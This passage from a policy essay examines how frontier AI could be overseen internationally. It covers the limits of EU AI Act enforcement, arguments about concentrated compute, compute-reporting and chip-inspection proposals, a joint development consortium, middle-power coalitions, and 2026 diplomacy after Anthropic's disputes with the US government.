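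The European Commission enforces the AI Act through the European market. It can collect a fine from a developer's European subsidiary and customers, but American courts have traditionally declined to enforce foreign penalties. The Commission can forbid sales in Germany, but it cannot shut down a server in Virginia, and Articles 91 and 92 of the Act do not let its staff enter an American data centre.

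A developer can also stay outside the Act by not selling a model in Europe. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", so the AI Office has little basis for demanding it. European law is therefore least likely to cover the most dangerous models, which developers release to the fewest people.

The AI Office would face a harder problem if the US Commerce Department issued another letter like the one in June. The Office's staff are foreign nationals, so Anthropic would risk criminal penalties in the United States for giving them access and a fine in Europe for refusing. Anthropic would presumably obey the US order and take the model off the European market. The Commission's strongest sanction, removing the model from that market, would then have no effect.

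RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access even when no American order forbids it, because the office is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Still, the EU's rules are published, so a foreign government can at least read the AI Act and argue about what it requires. The White House scheme for previewing models, by contrast, relies on a classified threshold, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that officials had no plans to publish the framework for vetting them.

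### Two arguments about concentrated compute

Some researchers see the concentration of compute in a few countries as the best hope for international control of AI. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) set out the basis for this view in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that compute is easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and that a few companies control its supply. The argument runs as follows:

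1. Nobody can train a frontier model without a very large number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
2. A handful of companies make those chips, and a handful of countries hold most of them.
3. These countries can therefore find the large training sites and cut off anyone who breaks an agreed rule.
4. A few governments can reach an agreement, and watch each other keep it, more easily than many can.
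5. So concentrated compute makes an international agreement easier to reach and verify.

The first two premises hold well for now, since the United States and China together have nearly nine-tenths of the mapped compute. Both premises may weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute, and a training run spread over two dozen sites would be harder to recognise than one at a single site.

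The third premise is about what governments can do, not what they want. The fourth is right about the number of parties but leaves out that when there are only a few, each is indispensable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range missiles and let inspectors watch, which would have been much harder among thirty nuclear powers. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. In a June debate recorded by Hansard, a member of the House of Lords made a similar point about AI, saying that any agreement depends on the Chinese and the Americans, and that the Americans prefer to lead the world.

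The same concentration supports a much gloomier argument:

1. A developer can keep a safety commitment only while it has compute and a say over how its models run.
2. Most of the compute that frontier models need is under one government's authority.
3. That government can cut off a model, or the people who test it, faster than a court can respond.
4. A safety commitment therefore survives only if that government tolerates it.
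5. So one government has a veto over everyone's safety rules.

Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, comes close to this conclusion when she describes everyone else as beholden to the country where the best models are made. The June order is strong evidence for the third premise. But the fourth does not follow from the first three, because cutting off a model is different from changing its rules. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for eighteen days and kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance throughout. The US government has shown that it can stop a company from selling a model, but not that it can make a company sell one without limits, since Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. The conclusion also leaves out China, whose developers follow Beijing's rules rather than Washington's.

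The veto argument is sound in a narrower form. The US government can veto foreign testing of American models before release, and it can make a commitment so costly that only a rich and determined company will keep it.

The two arguments are compatible, because concentration gives more power to the governments that hold the compute. Few developers can escape those governments' demands, whether they are for strict safety rules or for removing safeguards. How much to worry therefore depends on what the US and Chinese governments will want over the next decade, and the record of 2026 is of little help in predicting that. In June alone, the US government opposed one developer's limits as too strict and another of that same developer's safeguards as too weak.

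### The symmetry objection

The second argument would not apply to a careful developer that could operate from another country. But a host country that can protect a developer from its home government's pressure to drop safeguards can also protect one that its home government has ordered to adopt them. In both cases, the host's courts would refuse to enforce the American order, and the company would call it political interference.

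Past moves give this objection some weight. The Bitcoin miners who left China did so to escape a ban, and they kept mining. A careless AI developer could also move more easily than a careful one, because it could choose a host with cheap electricity and few rules without worrying about who else could access its weights. If governments made it easy to move compute out of reach, careless developers might well do so more often than careful ones.

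Supporters of a safe haven can answer that a host need not accept every developer. An EU country would hold an incoming developer to the AI Act's duties on testing and security, so a company fleeing regulation would gain nothing by moving there. But this answer only covers commitments that the host's law already contains. The AI Act leaves out defence, so for commitments such as Anthropic's limits on military use, the host would have to decide case by case which developers deserved protection. Officials would then be judging whether a foreign company's values were good, which is what critics accused the Pentagon of doing.

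The objection is stronger against a general policy of sheltering developers than against a single relocation. Anthropic could move to Vienna without making the world less safe, but a network of countries that promised to ignore American orders about AI would also protect the next developer, whatever its reasons for leaving.

### Proposals for shared control

The least intrusive proposal is to report large uses of compute. Egan and Heim suggest in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model and report them to the government, much as banks report suspicious payments. President Biden ordered American developers in October 2023 to report any training run above 10^26 calculations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More recently, Trump's AI task force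 said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

All of these reports go to the home government. Foreign overseers see them only if that government shares them, and a government in dispute with a developer would receive a list of sites and suppliers to pressure. Customers might also split a training run among several clouds to stay below the threshold. A reporting scheme would help international oversight more if companies sent the same report to several governments, but the US government could forbid this.

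Inspection would make it harder to lie in such reports. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check their snapshots by repeating small parts of the logged training. If a snapshot matches no declared run, the developer has hidden some of what the chip was used for.

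Inspectors would not need to examine many chips to catch a large violation. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a secret run and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they miss it is

(1 − f)^n

If a secret training run used a tenth of the chips, inspectors who sampled 50 would miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time. If it used only a hundredth, they would miss it 61 per cent of the time, and would need to sample about 300 chips to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors have a complete list of the chips. A developer could train undetected on chips it kept off the list, so Shavit's scheme also requires tracking who buys chips.

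The main objection is that the host government has to let the inspectors in. Neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's experts into buildings that hold its most valuable models and may also be used for military work. The method also checks only training, so an inspector could confirm the size of the run that produced Claude Gov without learning whether the Pentagon was using the model for surveillance.

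*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility, run jointly by member states, as the only place where anyone may develop the most advanced AI. Member states would prevent its development elsewhere by limiting the compute available for training. No single government could then press its own developer to drop a safeguard, because no national frontier developers would remain.

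A joint facility would still have to be in some country. CERN, the European physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, has agreements that keep both hosts' officials from entering without its consent, and an AI facility could have the same. Such agreements bind only the host, so they would not oblige the United States to keep supplying chips. A larger objection is that the leading countries would have to give up their advantage. Chatham House describes a US administration that prefers bilateral deals, often including the developers, and rejects inclusive decision-making on AI. A single facility would also have no rival developers that might notice its mistakes.

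The last proposal does not need American consent. In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). *Europe 2031*, a June report by a group of European researchers and investors, calls for a coalition with more bargaining power. In Key's summary, these countries need to control some indispensable part of the AI supply chain so that shutting them out would be too damaging for anyone to do. Britain is spending £1.1 billion on AI hardware partly for this reason. A paper from the University of Surrey adds that middle powers should negotiate guarantees of access with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

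The coalition would begin with little compute and little else to bargain with. Its best candidate for leverage is ASML, which depends on American parts. The Next Web reported that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". He expects the US government to treat its lead as a security asset and to share less of it.

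McBride may underrate what testers can offer. AISI's findings on Mythos in April were useful to American companies too, and in October the US administration let AISI back in within weeks. A coalition that pooled its testers could publish shared methods and examine every publicly available model, including Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download. It would still depend on developers and their governments for access to unreleased models.

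### The state of diplomacy

The limits on military AI that started Anthropic's dispute came from a contract, not a treaty. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which all have binding international rules. The nearest equivalent for AI is a 2024 Council of Europe convention. Britain had signed but not ratified it by June 2026, and a minister told the Lords that it creates no new human rights obligations, according to Hansard. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to national security work.

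On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a new agreement that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

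The plan for independent checks bears on the September dispute because a government that signed up to them could hardly ask its developers to keep models from foreign testers indefinitely. But Britain has published no text that would forbid this, and the announcement does not address states that press their own companies to remove safeguards. Britain also has to win over the United States, a G20 member, and proposing a rule against American policy would be an awkward way to begin. According to Chatham House, a US national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The Pentagon's demand of Anthropic now applies across the government's security agencies, and probably more widely.

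After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The incident channel could give each government some of the knowledge an overseer needs. But neither government has offered the other access to its models or data centres, and neither appears to want to protect a developer from its home government.

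One reported result of the Shenzhen meeting is relevant to the original dispute. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. A treaty with that requirement would cover part of what Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons covers, without depending on one supplier's contract. But the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Being "involved" could mean much less than approving each target, and neither government has said anything similar about surveillance.
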